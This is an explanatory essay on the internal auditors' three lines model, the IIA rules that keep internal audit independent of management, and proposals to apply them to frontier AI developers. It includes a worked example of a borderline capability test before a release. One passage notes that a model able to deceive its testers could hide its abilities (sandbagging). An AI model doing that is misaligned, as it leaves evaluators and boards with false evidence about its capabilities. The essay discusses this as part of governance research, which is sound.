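# The three lines model and independent internal audit as a template for reviewing AI developers

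## The three lines model and where it came from

The three lines model divides responsibility for risk within an organisation. The first line is the people who build and sell its products, and they are responsible for the risks those products bring. The second line is the risk and compliance specialists who advise and challenge them. The third line is internal audit, which tells the board whether the first two are managing risk adequately. Financial firms worked this way before anyone wrote it up as a general model. The best-known version comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body that recommends it to organisations of every size and kind. Since 2022, researchers have also proposed it for companies that build the most capable AI systems, and they are most interested in the third line.

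### The board's problem

A company's board oversees the executives and can replace them, but most of its members work for the company only part-time. They meet a few times a year, read papers the executives have prepared, and question those same executives. *The IIA's Three Lines Model* (2020), the institute's main paper on the subject, describes the arrangement as a chain of delegation. Stakeholders entrust oversight to the board. The board gives authority and resources to management, meaning the chief executive and everyone who answers to them. Management then reports back on results, forecasts and risks. In some countries the chief executive also sits on the board or even chairs it.

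Executives choose which risks to take, and they also give the board the information it uses to judge them. Their pay and standing usually depend on the outcome. Their reports can mislead the board even when they are honest, because a manager who built a safeguard and believes in it will report that it works, and is probably the last person to notice that it doesn't. More reports from the same people would not help the board much, so it needs somebody inside the company who knows the business well and does not answer to the chief executive.

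### How the lines work in a bank

In a bank that lends to small businesses, the first line is the loan desk, made up of the officers who find borrowers, price the loans and approve them, and their managers. They are accountable if borrowers default, and they also run the everyday checks, such as verifying a borrower's accounts. The IIA counts support staff in the first line too, though it acknowledges that some people put functions like human resources in the second.

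The risk department belongs to the second line. Its staff work out how much the bank can safely lend to any one industry, watch for late payments, and tell the loan desk when they think it has misjudged a borrower. Compliance officers do similar work on lending law. The IIA describes these roles as providing expertise, support, monitoring and challenge. The loan desk remains responsible for its loans and their risk, even after these specialists have reviewed them.

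The second line does not solve the board's problem either. The head of risk may have a direct line to the board, and at some regulated financial firms the law requires one. But the IIA holds that second-line roles are "never fully independent from management, regardless of reporting lines", because their advice and challenge feed into management's decisions. A risk officer who helped to set the lending limits has a stake in defending them.

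The bank's internal auditors make no loans and set no limits. They might pull a sample of loans, trace each one from application to payment, interview the officers, and check how the risk department arrived at its figures. They report their findings to management and the board. The board, usually through its audit committee, hires and fires the chief audit executive, who leads the auditors, and approves their plan of work. The IIA's more detailed rules on independence are based on that reporting line.

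Some regulators have written this division of labour into their rules. The Central Bank of the UAE, for example, tells banks to use "three lines of defence" against operational risk, the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems. Business-line managers identify and control the risks, risk management and compliance act as control functions, and internal audit provides independent assurance. The bank's external auditor and its regulator are outside all three lines. In the IIA's scheme, outsiders add further assurance where the law, the board or management calls for it.

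The IIA describes the lines as roles that people perform at the same time, although the word "line" suggests a sequence in which a loan passes from the desk to the risk department and then to the auditors. The roles need not match the organisation chart, and one person can hold a first-line and a second-line role at once. The institute says the board is logically a line too, but that it left out the label to avoid confusion.

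### Assurance, and two ways for a control to fail

Auditors give the board assurance, which is a conclusion, backed by evidence, about whether risk management and controls work. The IIA's definition adds that the auditor must compare the thing under review with established criteria, and this separates assurance from an opinion. For example, a report that 52 of 60 sampled loans had the approvals required by bank policy is more useful to the board than a statement that lending "looks prudent", because the board can ask about the other eight loans.

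Managers give the board assurance about their own work, and the second line adds more. The IIA argues that the board can place more confidence in the conclusions of the third line, internal audit, because those auditors are independent of management. Internal auditors can give limited assurance or, with more checking, a stronger level called reasonable assurance.

A control is any measure that keeps a risk within limits. Suppose the bank requires a second signature on every loan above £500,000. An auditor can ask whether the rule is well designed, meaning that it would keep the risk down if everybody followed it. It might not, since an officer could split a £900,000 loan into two of £450,000 and avoid the second signature. The auditor can also ask whether the rule operates as intended, meaning that people do what it requires. The second signatory may sign forms without reading them, or sign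 after the money has gone out.

An auditor can test a policy's design by reading the policy, talking to the people who use it and looking for ways round it. Testing its operation requires records from a stretch of time and access to the systems that hold them. If a company adopted a policy last month, an auditor can already test the design but has little operation to examine. Good results on one test are also weak evidence about the other. The IIA says a board wants internal audit to confirm that governance structures are "appropriately designed and operating as intended". The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, lists the design, implementation and operating effectiveness of controls as separate items in its guidance on external audits.

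### Two meanings of "internal audit"

In the IIA's sense, internal audit is a company function with its own head, a mandate to examine governance, risk management and controls across the organisation, and primary accountability to the board. People also use the phrase for any audit by an organisation's own staff, whoever they report to. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues use it in this looser sense in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), which sets out a procedure for a company's employees to examine an AI system during its development.

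An audit of that kind can be thorough, and employees may see much that outsiders never would. But under the looser meaning, the findings need not reach the board, and the head of a product can shelve them. When the bank's risk department reviews a batch of loan files, it is auditing in-house, but it is still the second line. Conversely, *The Blurred Lines of Organizational Risk Management* (2020), a guide to the model by the law firm Mayer Brown, allows the third line to draw on outside resources, as long as they are independent of the business lines and the core compliance function. An accounting firm that works to a board-approved plan and reports to the audit committee is doing internal audit in the IIA's sense, even if no employee takes part.

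The distinction matters for AI developers because a company can employ many people to test its models and still have no internal audit function. Adopting a third line, as some have proposed, would mean setting up that function.

### From banking practice to a published model

No single person or paper seems to have invented the three lines model. Mayer Brown, writing in 2020, dated the concept to more than twenty years earlier. Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026*, a history and commentary from a risk software company, traces the written record back to a 2003 paper by the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's financial regulator. That paper, *Building a framework for operational risk management*, observed that many firms had already adopted a "three lines of defence" approach.

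"Many" may not have meant a large number of firms. The actuary Louise Pryor dates the FSA paper to July 2003, and a trade-press article on what appears to be the same review, *Op risk still at an early stage, says FSA*, says it was based on feedback from 22 UK financial firms. The regulator found operational risk management as a whole immature, but the phrase "three lines of defence" remained in use. In a later consultation, now on the website of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the FSA's successors, the regulator listed it among the governance topics that its expert groups had covered, along with risk appetite and the role of the board.

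In 2010, two European trade bodies, FERMA (the Federation of European Risk Management Associations) and ECIIA (the European Confederation of Institutes of Internal Auditing), issued joint guidance on article 41 of the EU's 8th Company Law Directive. The guidance covered how to monitor whether internal control, internal audit and risk management are effective, and it included a diagram of the three lines. The IIA adapted that version in January 2013, according to Protecht, and the IIA's international reach made its adaptation the standard.

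In that 2013 paper, *The Three Lines of Defense in Effective Risk Management and Control*, the IIA defined the first line as management control, the second as the oversight functions that management sets up, and the third as independent assurance. It placed the board and senior management outside the lines, as the parties the lines serve. The IIA was mainly worried about coordination at the time. Large organisations had acquired risk managers, compliance officers, quality inspectors and auditors, and in a passage quoted in Radical Compliance's *IIA Unveils New Three Lines Model*, the institute warned of "gaps" in controls and duplicated coverage.

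It is less clear whether the IIA intended anyone to build an organisation on the model. Norman Marks, a long-standing critic of the model, asked IIA leaders who had worked on the 2013 paper what it was for. In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines Model?*, he recalls them saying that they wanted to explain internal audit and how it relates to management and other providers of assurance, and that they did not intend a governance framework for organisations to adopt. This is one man's recollection, and in its later papers the IIA plainly does address organisations that want to apply the model. Still, his account suggests that the scheme began as a description and was later used as a template.

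Banking regulators did much to spread the model. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, referred to the three lines of defence in its 2015 *Corporate governance principles for banks*, and Protecht credits this with embedding the terminology across international banking. Mayer Brown notes that regulators made the approach mandatory in some cases. US rules for large banks forbid an executive who runs a front-line unit from overseeing an independent risk management unit.

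### The 2020 revision

The IIA proposed changes in June 2019 and published the new version on 20 July 2020. By then critics had called the model rigid and too preoccupied with defence, and smaller organisations often lacked the staff for three separate lines. "Risk management goes beyond mere defense," said Richard Chambers, then the IIA's president, in the IIA's announcement. The institute dropped the word from the title, and "Three Lines of Defense" became the "Three Lines Model". It also moved the emphasis from the lines themselves to six principles:

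1. Governance needs structures for accountability by the board, action by management, and assurance and advice from internal audit.
2. The board makes sure those structures exist, delegates responsibility and resources to management, and establishes and oversees internal audit.
3. Management's responsibility covers both first-line and second-line roles, which an organisation may blend or keep apart.
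4. Internal audit gives independent and objective assurance and advice on whether governance and risk management are adequate and effective.
5. Internal audit is independent of management's responsibilities. This rests on accountability to the board, unfettered access to people, resources and data, and freedom from interference.
6. All the roles together create and protect value when they are aligned with each other and with the interests of stakeholders.

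The third principle made the largest practical difference. In 2013, as Mayer Brown points out, the IIA accepted combined lines only "in exceptional situations", but the new text let any organisation combine the first two. The firm doubted that this would satisfy banking regulators who expect the second line to be truly separate from the business. The old diagram placed senior management above the lines, while the new one placed it within the first two and showed internal audit level with management instead of beneath it.

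The freedom to blend the first and second lines is a sensible concession to small companies. But an organisation can now follow the model with a second line that consists of a few people on its product teams, which leaves internal audit as the only line with any distance from the decisions under review.

### The 2026 statement

The IIA lightly revised the paper in September 2024 to match the glossary of its new professional standards, then replaced it on 8 July 2026 with *Assurance and Advice in Support of Effective Governance: Three Lines Model*. The new document is a Statement of Position, a form of official pronouncement by the institute's global board. IIA Nederland's *The IIA publishes updated Statements of Position* (2026), a notice from the institute's Dutch affiliate, also mentions a new diagram and a companion statement on internal audit's role in company-wide risk management.

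Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, finds the core structure unchanged but the discussions of accountability, independence, coordination and implementation longer. Protecht goes further and sees no material difference from 2020. Management still owns the risks and runs the controls, and internal audit still gives assurance and advice without taking on management's responsibilities. The IIA's 2020 paper already described the second line as providing "expertise, support, monitoring, and challenge", though Marks welcomes the focus on expertise and support as new, where earlier versions had the second line overseeing the first. Marks is more convincing when he asks whether anyone can still tell who belongs in the second line, given that an information security team both runs controls and advises other people on theirs. In 2013 the IIA named six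 kinds of second-line function, including security, quality and compliance. In 2020 it listed only subjects that such roles might focus on, and in 2026 it gives no examples.

The IIA now addresses the model chiefly to boards and puts more emphasis on the lines coordinating and relying on each other's findings. The fullest form of this is "integrated assurance", in which internal audit, risk management and compliance combine their work into one picture for the board. The IIA treats integrated assurance as a sign of maturity but does not require it. *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026), an IIA newsletter for directors, cites a survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals in which only 9% reported a mature integrated assurance effort.

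Closer cooperation makes it easier for internal audit to drift into second-line work and end up reviewing its own work. The IIA says that a chief audit executive who takes on second-line duties must have safeguards to protect the function's independence. Protecht is not fully persuaded, and says the two statements could be read as auditors expanding into risk managers' territory. That suspicion is fair, because the IIA is the auditors' professional body.

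In March 2026 comments on the draft, the Society for Corporate Governance (2026), which represents company secretaries and in-house lawyers in the United States, asked the IIA to make clear that the model is a conceptual framework, not a checklist for grading companies. The draft listed "essential elements" of independence, including reporting relationships, control over the scope of audits, unrestricted access to information and protection from retaliation. The society called these useful but did not want anyone to judge an audit function insufficiently independent merely because it lacked one or more of them.

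## The rules that make internal audit independent of management

The IIA's papers on the Three Lines Model cover independence only briefly. The detailed rules on independence are in the IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), which took effect on 9 January 2025. A company that sets up a new internal audit function has a year before the Standards apply, according to the IIA's *Chief Audit Executive's Guide to Domain III* (2024). Most of these rules are meant to prevent the executives under review from controlling the reviewer.

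### Why the board needs a second report

Economists would call the board's difficulty a principal-agent problem. The board (the principal) hands work to management (the agent), which knows more about the work and has somewhat different interests.

Suppose a bank's chief risk officer tells the board that a recession would cost the bank at most £40 million in bad small-business loans. If the figure is right, the board now knows how large the risk is, but the chief risk officer is part of management and is therefore another agent.

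The chief audit executive tells the board how far to trust the risk department's estimate. The auditors can assess it without producing their own, by checking whether the loan data are complete, whether the department followed its own method, and whether anyone changed an assumption after the first result came out badly.

The chief audit executive is also an agent, with a salary and a career to think about. If the chief executive could choose the auditors, dismiss them, or decide which files they see, their report would add little to the risk officer's. Auditors whom no executive controls can still be lazy or incompetent, and part-time directors may not notice. The IIA therefore needs rules that limit management's power over the auditors and rules for checking the auditors.

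### Nine standards and three parties

The part of the Standards that deals with all this is Domain III, "Governing the Internal Audit Function". It contains nine standards. In each one the IIA sets requirements for the chief audit executive, using the word "must", and then lists "essential conditions", which are things that the board and senior management should do so that internal audit can work. The IIA writes rules for auditors and has no authority over a company's directors, which is presumably why it words their duties as conditions. "Board" here usually means the audit committee. The main duties are these:

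| Standard | Chief audit executive | Board | Senior management |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1 Mandate | Gives the others the information they need to set the mandate; records it in the charter; checks periodically whether it should change | Discusses internal audit's authority, role and responsibilities; approves the charter that contains them | Says what it expects of internal audit; supports the mandate across the organisation |
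| 6.2 Charter | Writes and maintains the charter, and discusses it with the board and senior management | Approves the charter; reviews it when the organisation changes | Tells the board and the audit head what it would like the charter to cover |
| 6.3 Support | Gives the others the information they need to support internal audit; coordinates its board communications with senior management | Approves the audit plan, budget and resource plan; asks about restrictions; meets the audit head without senior management | Works with the board to give auditors unrestricted access to data, records, people and property |
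| 7.1 Organisational independence | Confirms independence to the board at least once a year; reports incidents that may have impaired it | Sets up a direct reporting line; authorises appointment and removal; gives input on pay | Places internal audit high enough to work without interference; asks for the board's input on pay |
| 7.2 Qualifications | Helps the board to understand what the job requires; keeps their own skills current | Approves the audit head's roles; identifies the qualifications needed | Works with the board on qualifications; handles appointment and pay through human resources |
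| 8.1 Board interaction | Reports plans, results and threats to independence; gives the board the facts of serious disagreements | Sets out what should reach it and how often; supports the audit head in disagreements | Gives its view of strategy and risk; helps to agree how matters reach the board |
| 8.2 Resources | Judges whether resources are sufficient; tells the board what a shortfall would mean | Discusses resources at least once a year; works with senior management on shortfalls | Works with the board to provide enough resources |
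| 8.3 Quality | Runs a quality programme; reports the internal results at least once a year | Approves performance objectives; assesses the function | Gives input on the objectives; joins the annual assessment |
| 8.4 External quality assessment | Plans an outside assessment at least every five years | Approves the plan; gets the full results directly from the assessor | Helps to set the scope; reviews the results and agrees on action plans |

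### What the board authorises

The charter records internal audit's mandate, which is its authority, role and responsibilities. It must also state the function's purpose, its reporting lines and its commitment to the Standards. If a manager refuses to hand over a file, the auditors can point to the charter, which the board approved. The IIA suggests that the charter also explain how auditors get access to records and how they and management settle disagreements.

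The IIA lets a board limit the scope of internal audit's mandate to some parts of the organisation or to some kinds of work, such as compliance. Its list of possible impairments to independence includes attempts by management to cut back a scope the board has already approved, but not a scope that was narrow from the start. A company's auditors could therefore be independent under these rules and never look at its most dangerous activity.

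The chief audit executive should formally consider at least once a year whether internal audit's mandate is still appropriate. Reasons to reopen it include an acquisition, a new law, or a significant change in the company's strategy or risks. AI developers would probably have such a reason every year.

The board should also meet the chief audit executive without managers present at least once a year, and the IIA regards quarterly meetings as leading practice. The chief audit executive should normally tell senior management about the discussion afterwards, unless it concerned, for example, an executive's misconduct.

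### Functional and administrative reporting

A chief audit executive usually has two reporting lines. Functional reporting runs to the board and covers the mandate, the audit plan, the budget, the findings, and the appointment and removal of the chief audit executive. Administrative reporting usually runs to an executive and covers day-to-day matters such as expenses and personnel paperwork.

The administrative line is partly a convenience, because directors who meet a few times a year can't easily sign expense claims. The IIA also thinks that reporting to a top executive gives the auditor access to senior management and the standing to challenge it. It recommends that the auditor report to the chief executive, but accepts another senior officer if there are safeguards. A lower reporting line creates its own conflict of interest. For instance, a chief audit executive who reports to the chief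 financial officer has to audit their boss's staff when auditing the treasury department.

The board approves the internal audit budget under standard 6.3, but the IIA's notes on the charter also list budget approval among administrative matters. Presumably an executive processes the budget and the board makes the final decision. A careful charter would state this explicitly.

The board authorises the hiring and firing of the chief audit executive, and management gives its opinion. The IIA adds that directors should take part in recruitment, and might read candidates' CVs and sit in on interviews. The board is involved in dismissals because, according to the IIA's guide, people might conclude that the post reports to the board "in form but not substance" if senior management could remove the chief audit executive without the board.

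Senior management prepares the chief audit executive's performance review and decides the executive's pay, with input from the board. *Standards Update*, a side-by-side comparison of the IIA's old and new rules, shows that the earlier text gave board approval of this pay as an example of functional reporting. The example was in an explanatory note and was never a firm requirement, but the current wording is still weaker.

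The weakest point in the scheme seems to be that a chief executive who cannot dismiss the auditor can still decide the auditor's bonus. Elsewhere in the Standards, the IIA warns that auditors may lose objectivity if their pay depends mainly on the views of the managers they audit. That warning is hard to reconcile with letting the chief executive set the pay of someone who audits the chief executive's company. Domain III does not prevent a board that worries about this from keeping the decision for itself.

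### When management restricts scope, access or money

The IIA lists situations that may impair independence. They include trying to narrow an approved scope, restricting access to records or people, pressing auditors to suppress or change findings, and cutting the budget until internal audit can no longer do what its charter describes. Management can also interfere by being slow to supply information.

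Suppose the bank's auditors ask for the lending team's emails and the head of lending refuses. The chief audit executive would normally raise the refusal with senior management first, so that any account the board hears is accurate and includes management's side. If they still disagree, and the dispute could stop internal audit from doing its job, the chief audit executive must give the board the facts so that it can decide whether to intervene. The annual confirmation of independence must also mention the incident. When senior management is blocking access, or the matter concerns one of its members, the chief audit executive can go straight to the board.

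Directors may also learn from a refusal to share information, perhaps more than they would have learned from the emails themselves. Some directors and executives may object that certain information is only for them. The IIA's guide suggests that chief audit executives reply that a restriction, especially one from senior management, may mean that management is worried about a particular risk and does not want the board to know.

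Disputes about money are harder to interpret, because a company may cut the audit budget for ordinary financial reasons. The chief audit executive must assess whether the money and staff are sufficient for the plan, look for ways to fill any gap, and tell the board how a shortfall would affect the work. The board can then get senior management to provide the resources or accept less coverage. The rules allow either outcome, and Standard 8.2 sets no minimum budget, so an AI developer, like any other company, would have to settle the amount itself.

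The board has the final say in all these disputes. The IIA also requires auditors who discover a breach of law or regulation to report it to someone with the authority to act, as the relevant laws and policies specify. That requirement is little help when the board sides with the chief executive without breaking any law.

### Auditors who review their own work

An independent internal audit function can still have auditors who are not objective, because objectivity is each auditor's state of mind and a good reporting line does not guarantee it. An auditor who designed a bank's loan-approval process last spring may face no pressure from management and still miss flaws in the process. The IIA calls this self-review bias.

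The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) prohibits auditors from assessing specific activities for which they used to be responsible. If an auditor was responsible for an activity within the previous 12 months, the IIA presumes that objectivity is impaired. The prohibition itself has no end date, so the 12-month limit is best read as applying only to the presumption. After that, people have to judge whether objectivity is impaired. The rule would matter to any company that recruits auditors from its own technical teams, since the people who understand the systems also built them.

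Advising managers raises a milder version of the same problem. Internal auditors may advise on a new process and audit it later, but the chief audit executive must first confirm that the advice does not impair objectivity, and must consider objectivity when choosing staff for the audit. If some auditors advised the loan desk on the design of its second-signature rule, different auditors should test it.

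Auditors must report any conflict to the chief audit executive, who can move them to other work, postpone the audit, change its scope or bring in an outside firm. If a conflict is discovered after the audit and casts doubt on its findings, the chief audit executive must raise it with the people affected. Chief audit executives must disclose their own conflicts to the board.

### When the head of audit also runs risk management

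In some companies the chief audit executive also runs part of the second line. The company may be too small for a separate compliance department, or a new regulation may require controls quickly and the auditors know the most about it. The IIA (2026) found in its North American survey that 34% of chief audit executives were also responsible for company-wide risk management in 2025, and that the share had risen.

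Putting one person in charge of both risk management and internal audit undoes much of the solution to the principal-agent problem. The board wanted one report on how large the risk is and another on how far to trust the first, but the same person now provides both. Ordinary audit staff also face a conflict of interest, because when they audit risk management they are auditing their own boss.

The IIA allows the chief audit executive to hold a role outside internal audit under certain conditions. If the role is permanent, the charter must describe it and the safeguards that go with it. The company must also find another source of assurance for that area, such as an outside firm that reports independently to the board. If the role is temporary, an independent third party must provide the assurance during the role and for 12 months afterwards, and the chief audit executive must plan how to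 hand the work back to management.

The IIA's two statements of July 2026 still require safeguards. The companion statement on risk management goes a little further. According to *Statements of Position*, the IIA's summary of the two, the chief audit executive may supervise other functions that provide assurance if safeguards are in place. Protecht lists the main safeguards as clearly defined roles, separation of advisory work from assurance work, and openness about real or apparent conflicts. The companion statement covers cases where internal audit does some of the risk management work itself and cases where the risk department reports to the chief audit executive.

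Protecht finds the advice largely sensible but doubts that safeguards settle every concern about self-review. It points out that auditors may set out several ways to design a control as long as they leave the choice to management, but that in practice it is difficult to describe the options without revealing which one is best. An outside firm that reports to the board is more reliable than a promise to keep the roles apart, because it gives the board back its second opinion. It also costs more, and companies that combine the roles are often trying to save money.

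### Who checks the auditors

The board appoints the chief audit executive, but directors may not know what qualifications the role requires. IIA standard 7.2 tells the chief audit executive to explain these to the board, which is slightly circular. Audit experience and a professional certificate are desirable, but a company may choose someone from another field if the rest of the team has the skills that person lacks. A technical company could therefore appoint an engineer to lead a team of trained auditors.

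The quality rules give the board firmer evidence about the internal audit function. The chief audit executive must assess the function's work and report the results every year. At least once every five years, a qualified, independent outsider must also assess it, and at least one member of the assessment team must hold the IIA's Certified Internal Auditor qualification. The board should receive the complete results directly from the assessor, so that neither the internal auditors nor the executives can edit them before the board sees them.

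Under the IIA's rules, staff from another department or a parent company do not count as outsiders. Two companies cannot assess each other, although three or more may do so in rotation. The assessment should cover the audit function's mandate and plan as well as the auditors' technique, so it could in principle reveal a function that does careful work on unimportant subjects.

The requirement for an external assessment every five years has some gaps. The chief audit executive selects the assessor, subject to the board's approval. A company may also substitute a self-assessment validated by an outsider, which is presumably cheaper and less thorough. And five years is a long time for a weak audit function to go unnoticed. The IIA partly concedes this by suggesting earlier assessments after a change of leadership or heavy staff turnover.

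### If the board says no

Directors and executives sometimes refuse an essential condition. For example, a board might decide that private meetings with the chief audit executive waste its time. The chief audit executive must then explain, with examples, how the refusal could affect internal audit, and should discuss alternatives, such as a monthly phone call from the chair of the audit committee. If everyone agrees that the alternative is good enough, the chief audit executive must write down why the original condition is unnecessary and what replaces it.

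If they cannot agree, the chief audit executive may conclude that internal audit cannot conform with the Standards. The IIA advises documenting the reasons for the refusal, sharing them with the board and senior management, and keeping them available for the next external assessor. Domain III contains no further penalty. *Standards Update* points out that a positive declaration of conformance is optional, so people outside the company may never hear of the matter.

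It is unclear whether the conditions are compulsory. The IIA raised this question in the title of a help page, *The Standards include "essential conditions"* (2024), but answered it only by describing the conditions and the meeting at which the chief audit executive must discuss them.

If a company has no board in the ordinary sense, the IIA lets "board" mean whoever governs the organisation at the highest level, which may be its head and senior managers. The chief audit executive must record how this limits independence and what safeguards might help. But where senior managers act as the board, internal audit still reports to the people it audits, whatever its charter says.

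The Standards are professional rules, and the IIA acknowledges that not every organisation has to have internal audit. Governance Authority's *International Professional Practices Framework*, a glossary entry on the IIA's guidance, explains that the Standards become mandatory only where a company's own policy, a regulator or a stock exchange's listing rules adopt them. Otherwise a company commits to them when its board approves a charter requiring internal audit to follow them, and the board can later amend that charter.

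## How the three lines would map onto an AI developer

The IIA leaves each organisation to decide which teams belong in which line. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, seems to have been the first to do this in detail for AI companies. His *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022, revised for journal publication in 2023) proposes a line for each team at a typical developer. He argued separately for the third line in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023, updated for publication in 2024).

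### Who would sit in each line

Schuett puts the people who research and build AI models in the first line. They have to identify the risks of their work, estimate how likely and how serious each one is, and reduce them, for instance by training a model to refuse dangerous requests or by limiting who can use it. Responsibility starts with the manager of a single AI product at a large technology company, or with the senior researcher who leads a project at a smaller lab. It then rises through the managers of broader areas to an executive such as the chief technology officer or chief scientific officer. Schuett advises against splitting the top responsibility between executives, because that can dilute it.

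The second line consists mainly of the risk management team and the legal and compliance team. They draft policies, train staff, and give the researchers expertise they lack, such as knowledge of a new law or of how to test for a dangerous capability. They also track measures like the number of incidents, and they challenge the first line when its methods don't work. A chief risk officer is accountable for the whole process. Schuett thought that the risk teams at big technology companies worried mostly about lawsuits and reputation, and he would widen their remit instead of setting up separate AI teams. Most of the smaller labs, however, had no risk team.

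A legal team belongs to the second line if it only writes opinions on whether a release is lawful, but to the first if it makes the decisions and answers for the company's compliance.

Safety teams are harder to place. Schuett says that technical safety, ethics, policy and governance teams could take on second-line work, but that they rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. He suggests workshops to change that, but concludes that companies should arguably not give them the work at all. His sample organisation chart puts research teams under a head of alignment, which is the work of making models behave as their developers intend. A team that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests has built a safeguard, and somebody else ought to judge whether it works. This may surprise people who think of the safety team as the company's internal check.

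The third line is internal audit. The auditors would interview research leads, sit in on development meetings and look for flaws in policies. They could hire a red team, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, to see whether the first two lines had missed a risk. They would also check whether the three lines were working. Large technology companies usually have auditors already, so Schuett would assign some of them to AI. A smaller lab would have to create a team or give at least one person the job. One person is a very low minimum, because a single auditor could read the policies and minutes but would struggle to check much of the technical work.

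### What internal audit might add

Schuett expects the model to close gaps between teams, expose safety practices that don't work, and give the board better information. He admits that his case is theoretical and rests on plausibility.

Gaps in risk coverage can arise when nobody is responsible for a risk, when two teams each assume the other is handling it, or when the responsible person lacks the time or knowledge to manage it. The model gives each risk an owner, and the auditors then look for risks that no owner is covering. Schuett answers the objection that such gaps are rare or minor by pointing to several moderate and severe cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm. He concedes that no public data link these cases to gaps in coverage. The argument about gaps is probably his weakest for internal audit in particular, because a company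 could close many of them just by writing down who is responsible for what.

The argument about ineffective practices is stronger, and Schuett counts it among the best. In his second paper he applies it to capability tests, which developers use to find out whether a model can do something dangerous. A developer may never test for a particular ability. Laboratory results may be a poor guide to how a model behaves in the world. The people who run the tests often built the model, and they may want to release it. Most tests measure only behaviour, so a model able to deceive its testers could hide its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging.

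Internal auditors could, for example, compare the company's list of tests with those of other developers, see how well early results predict later ones, or check whether the company keeps the promises in its safety framework. Several developers had promised to pause if their safeguards were inadequate for a model's abilities. A pause is very expensive, so the people involved have a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. Schuett suggests that auditors attend the meetings, interview staff and read the documents to find out whether a company is treating its promises as a formality.

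Schuett doubts that developers reliably take more care as the stakes rise, though he accepts that in obvious cases they may already take great care before their most important releases. He notes that Anthropic has written publicly about its difficulties in evaluating models.

Schuett's argument about the board draws on events at OpenAI in November 2023, when the directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. They reportedly felt that he had withheld important information. Altman soon returned, and some of the directors left. Schuett says it is difficult to tell what an internal audit function would have changed. An auditor might have told the directors whether the reports they received were accurate, but not whether to dismiss anyone. His more general point, that boards need independent information, is stronger. It applies especially to OpenAI and Anthropic, which have since involved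 their boards in decisions about dangerous models.

Schuett also suggests that employees could take concerns to the auditors. He lists some drawbacks of internal audit. Executives may gain informal control of the audit function, and few people know both auditing and AI. Audits also slow a company down. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions before it released GPT-4. Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of its methods, which could have delayed the release by weeks or months. He thinks such a delay would be good for society and perhaps for the company, but executives racing competitors may disagree.

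### An ambiguous test before a release

Suppose a company plans to release a model in ten days. Its safety framework requires stronger safeguards for any model that completes at least half of a set of simulated computer break-ins without human help. The model completes 9 of 20, or 45%, so the company can release it without them. But the testing software crashed in three of the 11 failures. If those runs do not count, the model completed 9 of 17, or 53%, and the company needs the stronger safeguards.

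The researchers, in the first line, report both figures, explain the crashes, repair the software and start repeating the three runs. The research lead works out what the stronger safeguards would involve and how long they would take. The lead and the executive above them own the risk, and they also want to release on time.

The risk team, in the second line, checks whether the test plan explains how to treat a crashed run. If it doesn't, the team might argue that the company should assume the higher figure until the repeat runs show otherwise. The researchers might answer that the other 17 runs are too few to justify a delay. The chief risk officer tells the board's risk committee about the disagreement and takes it to the chief executive, who in this example is the executive the framework names to decide. Suppose the chief executive accepts the 45% and releases the model on schedule.

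Internal auditors check whether the company made the decision in the way it had promised, not which figure is right. They compare the test plan with the logs to see whether anyone changed the counting rule after the result came in. They check that the report to the chief executive included the crashes, that the risk team saw the logs and not just a summary, and that somebody recorded the team's objection. They would probably look at earlier releases too. One generous reading of a close result may be a fair judgement, but five in a row would suggest that the threshold isn't constraining the company's decisions.

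Most of this work would happen after the release. If the auditors are already reviewing the process and find that the researchers' report leaves out the crashes, they should tell senior management straight away, and the board if management does nothing.

The board hears from the chief executive about the decision, from the chief risk officer about the risk, and from the chief audit executive about how far to trust the process behind both accounts. Directors can ask for the repeat runs and, if the company's rules allow it, delay the release. They can also make management fix the counting rule before the next test.

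The auditors must not set the threshold, choose the counting rule, design the safeguards, accept the remaining risk or approve the release, because they would later be reviewing their own work. Schuett comes close to this limit when he suggests that auditors oversee discussions of test results and challenge biased interpretations. An auditor who joins such a discussion and argues for 53% is doing the risk team's job, and a different auditor should then review the discussion.

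An auditor who believes that a model is dangerous can warn the chief executive and the board but cannot stop the release. This limit protects the auditor's independence, though some people will think that a safety function without a veto is not worth much. An auditor with a veto would share responsibility for every model released, and would have the same reason as everyone else to insist that it had been safe.

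### Where the companies' existing bodies fit

The large developers have set up various safety bodies, but few correspond neatly to one of the three lines. The table below draws on the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute compares the companies' published frameworks using evidence up to 3 June 2026.

| Company | Body or role | Powers and duties | Closest place in the model |
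|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Reviews reports on capabilities and safeguards; makes recommendations to leadership | Second line |
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | Oversees decisions for the board; may reverse them | Board |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | Approves relevant development and release decisions; oversees the scaling policy | First and second lines |
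| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Receives briefings and decisions; must approve certain risk reports, as must the board | Outside the lines, beside the board |
| Google DeepMind | AGI Safety Council and other councils | Reviewed plans for responding to risks under an earlier framework | Probably second line |
| Meta | Chief AI Officer | Approves releases; oversees testing and safeguards | First line |
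| Meta | Director of Alignment and Risk | Carries out risk assessment; may also approve releases | First and second lines |
| xAI | Risk owners | Reduce the risks assigned to them | First line |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is the clearest second-line body on the list. It studies how a model could cause harm and recommends safeguards, which leadership can accept or reject. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) of SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that leadership can also decide without the group. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove leadership's power to override the group.

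That remedy is odd under the three lines model. If leadership had to obey the group, the group would be making the decisions and someone else would have to challenge them. A rule that leadership must always consult the group, and tell the board's committee whenever it rejects the group's advice, would fit the model better. The committee can already reverse a decision, so it mainly needs to hear about the disagreement in time to do so.

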